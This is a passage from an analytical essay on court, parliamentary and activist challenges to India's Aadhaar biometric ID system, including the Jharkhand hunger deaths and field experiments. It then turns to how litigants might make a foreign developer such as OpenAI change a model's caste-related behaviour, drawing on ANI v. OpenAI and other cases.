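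The judges disagreed most sharply about how Aadhaar worked. The majority found that the system did not allow mass surveillance, relying heavily on a PowerPoint presentation by UIDAI's chief executive. According to the presentation, UIDAI collects little data and never learns where or why someone's identity was checked. Chandrachud, however, concluded that the logs of these checks could reveal where a person had been over the previous five years. He also noted that a foreign company, L-1 Identity Solutions, owned the software for finding duplicate enrolments, and that neither the government nor UIDAI had the source code. UIDAI was therefore vouching in court for a system it could not fully inspect. It also handled complaints about its own conduct.

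Chandrachud also put the burden of proof on the government. He agreed that getting welfare to the right people was a legitimate aim, but held that the state had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail. He would have struck down the whole programme, partly because of how Parliament had passed the Act. The government would have had to stop using the data at once, and to destroy it after a year unless Parliament passed a new law that met his objections. Phone companies would have had to delete their Aadhaar data immediately.

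### Private use returns

Section 57 had allowed "any body corporate or person" to use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity. Sikri objected that the section allowed this for any purpose, and he narrowed it to purposes backed by a law. He also objected that the section allowed such use under a mere contract, which failed the test of legality, and that it would enable the "commercial exploitation" of people's biometric and demographic information.

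He left it unclear whether companies could use Aadhaar if Parliament passed a law allowing it. Bhushan struck out only the words about contracts. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* interprets his opinion as allowing Parliament to let companies use Aadhaar again through a law that passes the privacy test.

The government used that opening in March 2019, when it issued an ordinance, a temporary law made without Parliament. Parliament replaced it with a permanent amendment in July. The amendment deleted Section 57 but allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. Other organisations could use it if UIDAI was satisfied with their security and either a law or the government permitted the use. The amendment also carried out some of the court's instructions by letting children cancel their number after turning 18 and letting individuals bring criminal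 complaints, which previously only UIDAI could do.

Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court agrees to hear challenge to validity of Aadhaar Amendment Act* concluded that the changes had "effectively reversed" the ruling on Section 57, which is true of the practical result. The government can reply that the majority objected to private use without a law, and that there is now a law and customers have a choice. But if the majority objected to commercial exploitation itself, consent and a new statute do not answer the objection, particularly where a customer has no convenient alternative.

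Vombatkere and Wilson went back to court. Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance* summarises their argument that commercial use of the data is arbitrary and violates dignity. They also argued that it threatens national security, because no government authority verifies the information people give when they enrol. On 5 July 2019, the day after the lower house passed the amendment, the Supreme Court asked the government to respond. In November it asked for a response to a second petition, which challenged the amendment itself. Other petitioners asked the court to reconsider the 2018 judgment, but it refused by four votes to one in January 2021, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

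The government extended private use again before the court had ruled on the amendment. On 31 January 2025, the government issued rules that let private companies apply to use Aadhaar checks to deliver their services, as ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) reported. The government's announcement, Digital India's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), described the aim as improving transparency and inclusivity in decision-making.

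In Gizbot's *Government Relaxes Restrictions on Aadhaar Authentication Raising Major Privacy Concerns*, a lawyer who had worked on the original challenge called the rules an attempt to "re-legislate" Section 57. The case against the 2019 amendment was still pending at that point, more than five years after it began. Khaitan & Co's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities* expected the change to drastically cut businesses' cost of checking customers' identities, but found the criteria for approving applications ambiguous and rather subjective. Under the rules, a company needs a ministry's approval, which Section 57 had not required, but outsiders cannot easily predict or check what the ministry will approve.

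The Supreme Court was still hearing new complaints about Aadhaar from families in 2026. The 2018 majority had named the Central Board of Secondary Education among the bodies that could not make Aadhaar compulsory. Jain (2026) reported in July, in *Will Ask CBSE To Give Opt-Out Option In APAAR Consent Forms*, that the court would ask the same board to let families opt out of a student identity scheme linked to Aadhaar.

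In June 2026, the same court asked the central and state governments to respond to a lawyer with a quite different aim. He wants to stop officials from accepting Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, address or age. According to The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States' response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026), he complains in his petition that "infiltrators and illegal immigrants" use the number to obtain other documents. People who want to make life harder for a vulnerable group can also use the rules that let anyone sue in the public interest.

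### Jamaica and Kenya

Courts in other countries used the Indian judgments before India had settled what they meant. In Jamaica, Julian Robinson, an opposition politician, challenged a 2017 law that required everyone to enrol in a biometric identity system and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court of Jamaica struck down the entire law in April 2019. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes relied heavily on India's 2017 privacy ruling. He also found Chandrachud's dissent, issued seven months earlier in a case decided by four votes to one, more persuasive than the majority's reasoning.

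The Jamaican law was harsher than India's, which helps explain the different result. Timing probably mattered too, because Jamaica had not yet rolled out its system and the judges did not have to consider what would happen to people who already depended on it. Jamaica's parliament passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

The outcome in Kenya fell between the two. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to obtain identity papers, challenged a national biometric system called Huduma Namba. In April 2019 the High Court allowed enrolment to continue but barred the government from making it compulsory or denying services to people who had not enrolled. More than 35 million people registered within a few months. In January 2020 three judges drew on both Indian judgments. Like the Indian majority, they accepted a biometric database in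 principle but removed parts of it, here the collection of DNA and home locations. They also barred the government from going ahead until it had a proper legal framework for protecting the data.

Kenya's government issued regulations and began to roll out identity cards in November 2020. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, sued, and in October 2021 the High Court declared the rollout invalid because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The ruling rested mainly on the country's Data Protection Act of 2019, not on the Indian cases. It also gave the government a specific task, and outsiders could check whether the government had done it.

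### When the defendant is a foreign developer

The petitioners in all three countries had a constitutional right that bound their opponent. Such rights mainly restrain governments, whereas someone who objects to a model's answers usually faces a company. Indian law applies these rights more widely than most. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce the rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties as well. A Dalit litigant might also invoke Article 17, which abolishes untouchability and binds individuals as well as the state. But a court would have to accept that a model's preference for the name Sharma amounts to a practice of untouchability, which would extend the law considerably.

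India's government also could not avoid the Supreme Court. Its Attorney General appeared, answered questions and made promises that the judges wrote into their ruling. A foreign developer can first dispute the court's jurisdiction, as OpenAI did when the news agency ANI sued it in Delhi. Even if it loses, its staff and servers may be abroad. Even where jurisdiction is certain, judges who would not investigate Indian officials' breaches of the interim orders on Aadhaar would find it harder still to investigate a company in California.

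The third advantage was that the court could void a law. When it struck down part of Section 57, companies throughout India lost their legal authority to use Aadhaar, and the ruling took effect without anyone having to understand the software. No Indian statute gives a model its values, so a court would have no law to void. It would have to order the developer to change how the model behaves and then find someone to test the result. The Aadhaar judges relied on the defendant's slides to understand a fingerprint database, and judges might well rely on the developer in the same way to understand a language model.

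Litigants could avoid some of these problems by suing whoever uses the model. Aadhaar ran on code from a foreign company, L-1 Identity Solutions, but the petitioners did not need to sue it. They sued the Indian agency that used the software, and Chandrachud would have frozen the database regardless of who owned the code. If an Indian welfare office used an American model to screen applications, a rejected applicant could likewise bring a constitutional claim against the office. A court could then stop the office from using the model, but it could not make the developer correct the model, and private employers could keep using it.

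Delay would also cause a different problem in a case about a language model. Over six years, Aadhaar became so large that judges were reluctant to remove it, but a language model is more likely to be out of use before the judgment. A ruling at the end of 2026 on a model in use six years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, would have little practical value. An interim order would therefore matter even more than it did in the Aadhaar case, and it would have to cover the model's successors as well as the version the petitioner tested. Unlike India's government, the developer could not pass a law to reverse a judgment it had lost.

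## Parliament and campaigners against Aadhaar

India's Parliament examined Aadhaar before the Supreme Court did, and Parliament's finance committee rejected the first bill in December 2011. Enrolment continued because the government did not think it needed the bill. Campaigners then spent years recording what happened to people the system failed. They never stopped the government from requiring Aadhaar for welfare, but they helped push officials to make exceptions.

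### The committee's rejection

The bill would have given UIDAI a statutory basis. The finance committee, which had members from both houses and several parties, spent a year examining it. Yashwant Sinha of the BJP, then in opposition, chaired the committee. It heard from banks and industry, and from critics such as the economist Reetika Khera and the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan.

Some of their warnings proved accurate. The Standing Committee on Finance's *The National Identification Authority of India Bill, 2010* (2011) recorded a fear that people without a number would lose food entitlements, although the government called enrolment voluntary. R. Ramakumar, another economist, told members that up to 15% of people could not enrol with fingerprints because so many Indians do manual work. The planning ministry replied that this figure might not hold everywhere, but conceded that failure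 to enrol "is a reality". The committee also objected that India had no data protection law (Parliament did not pass one until 2023), that nobody had done a full feasibility study, and that the technology was untested on 1.2 billion people.

Four members dissented, three of them from the governing Congress party. Prem Das Rai, the fourth, argued that linking a person to a number could give poor people access to their rights, and that Parliament should amend the bill instead of starting again.

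The committee could only advise. The Attorney General had told it that executive power "operates independently" of any bill, which meant that UIDAI could continue without Parliament's approval and opponents would need a majority there to stop it. Ramanathan answered that the constitution limits executive power, and that ministers may not infringe rights just because Parliament has yet to legislate. In January 2012, weeks after the rejection, the cabinet raised UIDAI's enrolment target from 200 million people to 600 million.

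### The money bill

The BJP won power in 2014 and took up the scheme that Sinha's committee had criticised. Its 2016 bill let the government make Aadhaar compulsory for benefits, which settled one of the committee's questions. The Centre for Internet & Society (2016), an Indian research organisation, complained that the bill addressed none of the committee's concerns.

A money bill needs the approval of only the lower house of Parliament, the Lok Sabha, while an ordinary bill needs that of both houses. The upper house, the Rajya Sabha, has 14 days to recommend changes to a money bill, which the Lok Sabha may ignore. As Patel and Luthra explain in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut?*, Article 110 of the constitution reserves this procedure for bills that contain only provisions on listed financial matters, such as taxation, government borrowing and spending from the Consolidated Fund (the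 government's main account), and matters incidental to them. The Speaker of the Lok Sabha certifies that a bill qualifies.

The government lacked a majority in the upper house, and *Money bill is latest in Modi's governance model* (Mehta, 2016) called the money bill classification a subterfuge. Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, defended it by citing the bill's "pith and substance" (*Jaitley argues why Aadhaar is money bill*, Governance Now, 2016). On this view, the bill was essentially about spending public money on benefits. But the bill also let private companies use the Aadhaar number for any purpose, which is hard to describe as incidental to public spending.

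The Lok Sabha passed the bill by voice vote on 11 March 2016. Five days later the Rajya Sabha debated it for almost five hours, according to SFLC.in's *How Parliament Debated the Aadhaar Bill, 2016*. Business Standard's *5 changes RS wanted in Aadhaar Bill, legal challenge next* reported that the opposition carried five amendments by 76 votes to 64. The Lok Sabha rejected all five the same evening. The Supreme Court later dealt with much of the same ground:

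| Upper house's amendment | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Let anyone delete their number | The court gave this right only to people enrolled as children |
| Offer another form of identification to people who choose not to enrol | The court let the government require Aadhaar for welfare |
| Allow disclosure of data for public emergencies or public safety, not "national security" | The court struck down the section |
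| Add an independent official to the committee that approves such disclosures | The court wanted a judge involved instead |
| Delete the clause on private use | The court struck down part of it in 2018, and the government reopened private use in 2019 |

An upper house with its ordinary powers could therefore have forced a negotiation over most of these points in an evening. The petitioners had to wait two and a half years for the court's ruling, and they got less on the two amendments that would have most helped people who did not want an Aadhaar number.

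Jairam Ramesh, the Congress politician who had proposed the amendments, challenged the Speaker's certificate in court. The Attorney General replied that judges could not review it, according to Legally India's *SC hears the Aadhaar #NotAMoneyBill Challenge*. In 2018 the Supreme Court's majority accepted the Act as a money bill, largely because it treated the welfare provisions as the core of the law. Justice Chandrachud dissented, holding that the certificate was unconstitutional, and restated that view when the Supreme Court of India (2021) refused to reopen the judgment.

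By then another bench had questioned the majority's 2018 ruling. In November 2019, five judges hearing a case about tribunals referred the issue to seven judges, ThePrint reported. The answer depends largely on how the court reads the word "only" in Article 110. The court said in October 2023 that it would set up the larger bench, according to OrissaPOST's *Supreme Court to constitute seven-judge bench to consider issue* (2023), but Supreme Court Observer still listed the case as pending in July 2026.

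The following month the court reviewed 29 matters awaiting large benches. Chief Justice Surya Kant said some "may have become academic", as Roy reported in *Supreme Court moots dedicated afternoon slot to hear long-pending Constitution Bench matters*. The court set dates for two seven-judge hearings, on sales tax and the privileges of state legislators, according to The Pioneer's *7-judge SC bench to hear issue concerning legislative privileges on Oct 6* (2026). The government used the money-bill procedure again that summer, for a law adding judges to the Supreme Court.

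Seven judges could still find that Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act unlawfully. Because more than a billion people are enrolled, the judges would probably give Parliament time to pass it again.

### Recording hunger

The Right to Food Campaign, a loose network of organisations and individuals, grew out of a 2001 Supreme Court case about hunger. Its members already knew the ration system, through which poor households buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers. When officials began to require Aadhaar for rations, local activists could find the people who had stopped receiving grain. Rethink Aadhaar, a network of activists, lawyers and researchers, publicised such cases nationally and campaigned against making Aadhaar compulsory.

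Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old Dalit girl, died in Simdega district in the eastern state of Jharkhand on 28 September 2017. Activists told Scroll.in that officials had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her school, which served a midday meal, had closed for a festival, and she had eaten almost nothing for about eight days. Members of the Right to Food Campaign and NREGA Watch investigated and published a report. The story became national news, and campaigners began to investigate other deaths in the same way.

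The Right to Food Campaign's *Fact-finding in Lukhi Murmu's death in Hiranpur block of Pakur (Jharkhand)* (2018) shows how the campaigners worked. Murmu, aged 30, died on 23 January 2018. Five days later, four named investigators reached her village and interviewed her family, neighbours, a local health worker and the ration dealer. The next day they met five officials, including the head of the district administration, and spoke to two more by telephone. Another team had visited the village of Premani Kunwar, a 64-year-old widow, in early December 2017 to investigate her death. The campaign's *Report of fact finding into the death of Premani Kunwar* (2017) states that she had been entitled to 35 kilograms of grain and a pension of 600 rupees a month.

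The investigators could check those entitlements even if nobody could establish the medical cause of death. They could find out whether a family had a valid card, when it last received grain and what the dealer said about it.

The campaign compiled the cases into a table of names, dates and circumstances, published in Countercurrents' *Starvation and Malnutrition in Jharkhand* (2018). A year after Santoshi's death, it counted at least 15 hunger deaths in the state over the previous twelve months. All 15 people were Dalits, Adivasis (members of India's indigenous communities) or from other castes that the state classes as backward. The Wire reported that five of the families had no ration card and five had had persistent trouble with biometric checks. The campaign did not attribute every death to Aadhaar. For Indradeo Mali, for example, it noted that his family had gone two months without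 rations but did not mention the Aadhaar number.

Officials disputed that these people had starved. According to NDTV, the district's report blamed malaria for Santoshi's death, while her family said she had died asking for rice. The chief minister ordered an inquiry and wanted its results within 24 hours. The Caravan's *Despite the constitution of a panel to probe deaths, Jharkhand's hunger crisis* reported that a local official had told an activist that the family's card was among those cancelled because they weren't linked to Aadhaar. The state's food minister blamed an order from its most senior civil servant to cancel unlinked cards.

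The two accounts of Santoshi's death are compatible, since a child who has barely eaten for a week is less likely to survive malaria. A medical certificate cannot show whether she would have lived with a valid ration card. But the dispute over the cause of death let officials avoid the simpler question of why the family had lost its rations, where the evidence against them was much stronger.

Santoshi's mother, Koili Devi, took that question to the Supreme Court. Her petition alleged that the authorities had cancelled about 30 million ration cards across India, many because they were not linked to Aadhaar. In March 2021 the judges called the matter too serious to treat as an ordinary dispute and asked the central and state governments to respond. The central government replied that people without Aadhaar could already use other documents.

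### The Jharkhand experiment

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) tested how often Aadhaar excluded people in Jharkhand and whether it reduced theft, which records of individual deaths could not show. The state was about to install fingerprint readers in ration shops and let the researchers decide at random which areas got them first. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. People in 87 sub-districts had to authenticate to collect their grain, while the other 45 got the readers later.

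The researchers then compared the grain that the government had sent to the shops with what households reported receiving. The difference is leakage, most of it theft. The fingerprint checks had three main effects:

- **Leakage:** no measurable fall.
- **Cost to beneficiaries:** a rise of about 17%, or seven rupees a month, in the average cost of collecting rations, including wasted trips.
- **Exclusion:** a loss of about 10% in the value of rations for households that had not linked Aadhaar to their cards beforehand, who made up 23% of the total.

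A fingerprint reader can confirm that the right person came to the shop, but the dealer can still hand over four kilograms and record five. The checks could therefore burden honest households without stopping theft.

In July 2017 the state began using the readers' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and it subtracted that amount from the next delivery. Leakage fell sharply, but many dealers no longer had the grain they were supposed to have left, and they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. About a fifth to a third of the government's savings came from households receiving less food. This estimate is weaker than the first because the policy took effect in every area at once, so the researchers had to rely on changes over time.

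The team estimated that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. It first circulated its results in February 2020, 17 months after the Supreme Court majority had called exclusion "unproven".

The same economists had found much better results in the state of Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports a randomised trial, covering about 19 million people, of biometric smartcards for paying public-works wages and pensions. Leakage from the wage programme fell by about 41%, and workers received their money faster and spent less time collecting it. The cards were separate from Aadhaar but used the same idea. People without a card could generally still collect their money, which probably explains much of the difference from Jharkhand.

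Survey evidence on Aadhaar is also more favourable. For *State of Aadhaar* (2019), the consultancy Dalberg surveyed more than 160,000 residents across India. About 80% of people who received rations, public-works wages or pensions thought that Aadhaar had made these benefits more reliable, and only 0.8% of respondents had lost a major benefit for an Aadhaar-related reason. These findings are consistent with Jharkhand's. In a country of India's size, a system that suits most users can still cut off millions of people, and a national average can hide problems in a state that handled the change badly.

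### What campaigners won

In October 2017, less than a month after Santoshi's death, the central government told states not to remove households from ration lists for lack of Aadhaar. On the same day, UIDAI issued instructions for failed fingerprint checks. Dealers were to try other methods, such as an iris scan or a one-time code sent to a phone, and then to accept other documents and record the exception. Earlier that year, after protests over a rule that schoolchildren needed Aadhaar for free lunches, the government had promised not to withhold meals from children without it. Delhi's government suspended fingerprint checks in its ration shops in early 2018.

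In August 2018, after months of protests, Jharkhand also dropped a related experiment that gave people near the state capital cash and made them buy their grain at close to the market price. The Right to Food Campaign (2018) had complained in June that the food department was withholding the findings of its own audit of the scheme.

These gains helped people who might otherwise have gone hungry, and they came faster than anything the courts ordered. But a dealer who wants to keep the grain can tell a customer that the machine has failed and not offer the fallback, and a family with no phone cannot receive a code. The campaign also demanded an end to compulsory Aadhaar for rations and every other public service, and subsidised grain for everyone in rural areas, but neither demand was met. In January 2024 the central government made Aadhaar-based payment the rule for the rural job guarantee,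 again with exceptions for particular cases.

### What would work against a foreign developer

Campaigners could document what ChatGPT did to a Dalit academic's fellowship application without OpenAI's permission, just as anyone could visit Lukhi Murmu's village without UIDAI's. They could record the prompt, the answer, the date and the consequence, and ask the institution involved for an explanation. Outside groups could then write tests to establish how often the fault occurs. The Jharkhand evidence needed both kinds of work, because the cases showed what exclusion does to a family and the experiment measured its scale.

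Harm from an AI model is harder to trace than harm from Aadhaar. Investigators of Aadhaar had ration cards and dealers' records to follow, but a job applicant may never learn that a model ranked the applications. India's Right to Information Act lets people demand documents from public bodies, but not from a private company in California. Campaigners would do better to start by asking Indian ministries, universities and public banks how they use foreign models.

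The same institutions could grant the sort of exceptions that campaigners won over Aadhaar. Those exceptions changed what officials and dealers did when a fingerprint failed, but did not change UIDAI's matching software. A university could likewise let applicants ask for a human to read a file that a model had given a low score. This would not need the developer's agreement, but it would not correct the model either. The university could also introduce the model in randomly chosen departments first, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint readers, so that researchers could measure the effect on Dalit applicants.

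A parliamentary committee could hold hearings too, though it might struggle to make an executive abroad attend. The 2011 committee failed to stop Aadhaar, but it put the planning ministry's admissions on the public record. Critics were still citing its report when the government brought back the bill in 2016.

Publicity works less reliably against a developer than against a government. Jharkhand's chief minister had to face voters, and the central government was under Supreme Court scrutiny when it told states to stop removing families from the lists. A foreign developer worries about its reputation and its Indian customers, but it can often quieten a scandal by fixing only the published example.

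## Suing a foreign developer in one's own courts

Unlike a campaigner, a judge can order a company to act. The Indian news agency ANI sought such an order in 2024, when it sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the case continues (*ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC*). But he took the provisional view that a court in Delhi could hear the claim, and that Indian copyright law covered training on American servers. Although OpenAI avoided the order, it is now contesting the point about its servers.

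Anyone who wants an Indian court to change a model's values would have to serve papers on the developer, establish jurisdiction, show that Indian law applies, prove a legal wrong and enforce the order. ANI got through the first three. It also complained of copying, which copyright law covers. Someone who objects to how a model treats Dalit surnames has no such ready-made claim.

### Serving papers and establishing jurisdiction

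A claimant normally has to notify the defendant formally before a court will decide anything. India and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, under which these papers go through an official authority in the defendant's country, often taking several months. ANI avoided this delay because OpenAI's lawyers appeared at the first hearing in the Delhi High Court, on 19 November 2024. A developer that plans to keep selling in a country gains little by avoiding formal notice and is more likely to dispute the court's jurisdiction.

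Justice Bansal found jurisdiction on two grounds. The Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it has its place of business, and ANI has its registered office in Delhi. The general rules of civil procedure let anyone sue where the defendant does business or where part of the dispute arose. OpenAI accepted that it offers ChatGPT to users across India, and ANI received the disputed answers in Delhi. Only the general rules would help with a complaint about caste, but they should be enough if the model gave its answer in India.

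OpenAI also relied on ChatGPT's terms of use, which send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. ANI replied that its rights came from a statute and that a contract could not waive them. Bansal found that the court had jurisdiction without discussing the clause. The clause might matter more to a subscriber who sues over a broken promise about the product. A job applicant marked down by an employer's model may never have agreed to the terms.

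Courts in other countries have also agreed to hear claims against American technology companies. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice allowed Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star, to sue OpenAI there, partly because OpenAI does business in the province. In Kenya, people who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor sued Meta. Meta argued that local courts had no power over a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024.

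In April 2025 Kenya's High Court also accepted jurisdiction over a claim that Facebook had promoted posts inciting violence in Ethiopia. The petitioners had filed the claim in December 2022, so the jurisdiction ruling alone took more than two years.

### Training on foreign servers

In response to ANI's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that an Indian court could not hear a complaint about training, which had taken place in the United States on data stored there, even if it could hear one about answers ChatGPT gave in India.

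Bansal agreed that the Copyright Act has no force outside India, but he described the storage of ANI's articles on American servers as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed them from India. If only the last step counted, a company could evade Indian law by moving that step abroad. He also declined to separate the model's training from its answers, because the answers depend on the training.

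He relied on a 2022 ruling against Telegram, in which the same court held that Indian copyright owners had a remedy even though Telegram's servers were in Singapore. The comparison is imperfect because Telegram's users infringed copyright in India by circulating copied course materials there, whereas OpenAI trained its models in America.

The two independent experts the court appointed disagreed on this point. Adarsh Ramanujan argued that training includes collecting the data, which happened partly in India. Arul George Scaria agreed with OpenAI that access from India was not enough. He cited Getty Images' case against Stability AI in London, where Getty did not press its claim about training because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom.

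Bansal's reasoning would be hard to apply to a complaint about values. ANI's articles started out in India, but the example answers that shape a model in post-training may have been written and used entirely in California. A claimant would do better to sue over an answer the model gave in India. The developer could then choose whether to fix the fault through training or some other way.

### Why ANI lost

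ANI wanted interim relief that would stop OpenAI from storing or using its work and block ChatGPT's access to ANI material on subscribers' websites. To get it, ANI had to show that it had an arguable case, that money could not compensate for the harm it would suffer while it waited, and that an order would do more good than harm in the meantime. Indian judges also consider the public interest, especially in intellectual property disputes.

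Bansal held provisionally that training was fair dealing, which section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act permits for "private or personal use, including research". Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train*, reported that Bansal reasoned that OpenAI used the scraped data privately and gave the public no access to it. Bansal also found that ChatGPT would not replace ANI in its market, and that it served the public by helping with education, translation and research.

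ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers was also unsuccessful. Its examples included an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, which ANI had translated from Hindi. Bansal found that the answers ChatGPT produced by searching outside sources were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. He was also not satisfied that the model had memorised ANI's work.

Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about memorisation in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed the Munich Regional Court that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The court held that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics and granted an injunction. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs and so was not itself an infringing copy.

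The German and English courts considered different kinds of model under different laws, but the difference between their rulings matters for remedies. A filter would stop ChatGPT from displaying lyrics, but the copies that the Munich judges found would remain in the model's parameters. Their reasoning could therefore require a change to the model itself, although that change would concern particular texts and not the model's opinions.

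### Harm to Indian AI and Indian users

Even if ANI had shown a stronger case on copyright, it would have struggled to get an interim order. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, so Bansal concluded that money could compensate ANI. He noted that ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or syndication income. It could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. An injunction could seriously disrupt OpenAI, and money might not make up for that if OpenAI later won.

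He thought an injunction would harm "the LLMs being developed in India" in particular, because models need a great deal of data and having to license it from many sources would make them economically unviable. Sarvam AI had launched a domestic language model five months earlier. He added that an injunction would also hurt the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free.

This part of the judgment is not fully convincing. The order ANI wanted against OpenAI would not have bound Sarvam, so any harm to Indian developers would have come from later cases that followed the ruling. ANI also did not ask the court to shut ChatGPT down, so the loss to users would have depended on how much worse the product became without ANI's material, and OpenAI had already stopped using ANI's website for training and search.

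Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasted the judgment with a government-led committee's proposals for dealing with the cost of licences. The committee wanted a single compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, in return for royalties set by law. Developers would still pay, but they would not have to negotiate with every publisher.

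Six organisations joined the case. Three, representing publishers and the music industry, supported ANI. The other three, an AI start-up and two think tanks, supported OpenAI. Users were therefore discussed mainly as people who would suffer if ChatGPT got worse, and nobody spoke for the people its answers might harm.

Bansal's reasoning would apply differently to a complaint about caste. A Dalit applicant has not offered to accept unfair treatment for a fee, and money is a poor remedy for a lost career opportunity. An order to treat identical résumés alike would take nothing useful from other users. An order suspending the whole model would be harder to justify, because many Indians, including Dalits, rely on it.

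The interim application took 20 months and 21 days of hearings, and users had moved on to newer models by then.

### The appeals

ANI appealed to a two-judge bench. According to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), ANI mainly argued that Indian law allows only specific exceptions to copyright and that private use and research do not include large-scale commercial exploitation. On 15 September the judges asked OpenAI to respond and listed the appeal for 5 December.

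OpenAI filed its own challenge on 21 November. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that accessing content does not breach copyright and that everything alleged in the training claim happened outside India. ANI answered that OpenAI's training starts with taking content from a website in India.

OpenAI won, but it still has good reason to contest the case. If training falls outside Indian copyright law, Indian publishers cannot challenge it in their own courts. If training is merely fair dealing, another publisher could bring better evidence of lost sales, or Parliament could narrow the exception. The July 2026 judgment concerned only the temporary injunction, and the main case continues (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, 2026).

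### Enforcing an order

An Indian court can punish a company for contempt and act against its property in India. OpenAI also earns subscription fees there and would not want to lose the market. These pressures may be enough to make it obey a narrow order, particularly one it can carry out with a change that applies only in India.

Enforcing the order in the United States would be much harder. American states generally have procedures for recognising foreign judgments that award money, but not for foreign orders governing how a company runs its product. In 2017, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked its enforcement in the United States. Since 2010, American law has also stopped courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that would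 have failed under American free-speech rules.

A court's order may also conflict with the developer's legal duties at home. OpenAI told the Delhi court that it could not delete ANI's articles without breaching an American legal obligation to preserve its training data. An order about future behaviour would be less likely to create such a conflict.

Someone would then have to check that the developer had complied. In India, a civil court can appoint a commissioner to carry out a scientific investigation. The commissioner could run a paired test on each new version of the model. The order would need to state how large a difference the court would tolerate and how long the tests would continue.

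### Which legal wrongs could reach a model's values?

**Defamation** law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. He later dropped the matter, and by late 2024 ChatGPT was cutting off answers that contained his name. This block protected Hood, but it also affected anyone else with his name and did not make the model less likely to produce false statements about other people.

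A settlement can go further than a judgment. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over false statements its AI made about him, and Meta settled by taking him on as an adviser on political bias. He gained some influence over a model's values without a court deciding what they should be. Dalits would find it hard to do the same, because courts seldom let one member of a very large group sue over a slur on all of it.

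Discrimination law is the closest legal fit for the complaint about caste. In Britain, an employer can break the law by using a seemingly neutral method that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage, unless it can justify the method. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. An employment appeal tribunal held in 2014 that caste can fall within ethnic origin. India has criminal laws against untouchability but no general civil law against caste discrimination by private employers, so a Dalit applicant in London may have a better claim than one in Delhi.

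Such a claim would usually be against the employer, so it would not oblige the developer to change anything. But a Dutch case suggests that a claimant can also target the company that built the system. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's advertising system had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts. Campaigners had gathered evidence by placing adverts and recording who received them, and a tester could gather evidence about a language model in a similar way. The institute's findings are not binding.

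**Data protection law** gives people rights over information about themselves. In the European Union, people can sue in the country where they live, and can ask a company to correct inaccurate data. These rights are more useful against a false biography than against a slanted answer about a border, because the answer about the border is not about the person complaining. A company might also be handling sensitive data unlawfully if its model guesses someone's caste from a surname. But India's 2023 data protection law sends complaints to a government-appointed board and stops civil courts from hearing matters within the board's powers.

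**Consumer law** covers misleading claims about products, so a subscriber who found a hidden instruction that broke OpenAI's promise about objectivity could argue that the company had misled its customers. Indian consumers can complain where they live, and a group can bring a joint complaint. A consumer commission can order a company to stop an unfair practice. But Indian consumer law excludes free services, so most ChatGPT users could not use it. A developer could also comply by withdrawing the promise and keeping the instruction.

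**Constitutional rights** may offer the widest remedy where they bind private companies, as they do in Kenya. The petitioners in the case about Ethiopia include Abrham Meareg, whose father was killed in 2021 after being targeted in Facebook posts. They want the court to make Meta pay compensation and change how Facebook promotes posts. If they win, a Kenyan judge will have to decide how specific to be in ordering an American company to change its software. Such a ruling would be a closer precedent for model values than any of the copyright cases, although Facebook ranks posts that people have written and a language model writes its own answers.

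The copyright cases are useful mainly for deciding where to sue. A court that can hear a publisher's claim against OpenAI can probably also hear a claim from someone ChatGPT has harmed in the same country. But copyright remedies require a company to stop using a particular work or to pay for it. They could even have the wrong effect on values. If Indian publishers forced developers to remove their articles from training data, future models might learn less from Indian sources and more from foreign reporting about India.

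To order a developer to change a model's values, a judge would need a legal standard for the model's behaviour. Equality law can supply one when the model assesses two identical résumés, because the judge can require the same result for both without deciding what views the model should express. No comparable rule covers how the model should describe affirmative action. If a judge invented one, the developer could fairly object that a single claimant had chosen the answer for every Indian user, including those who disagreed.

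## Suing a developer in its home country

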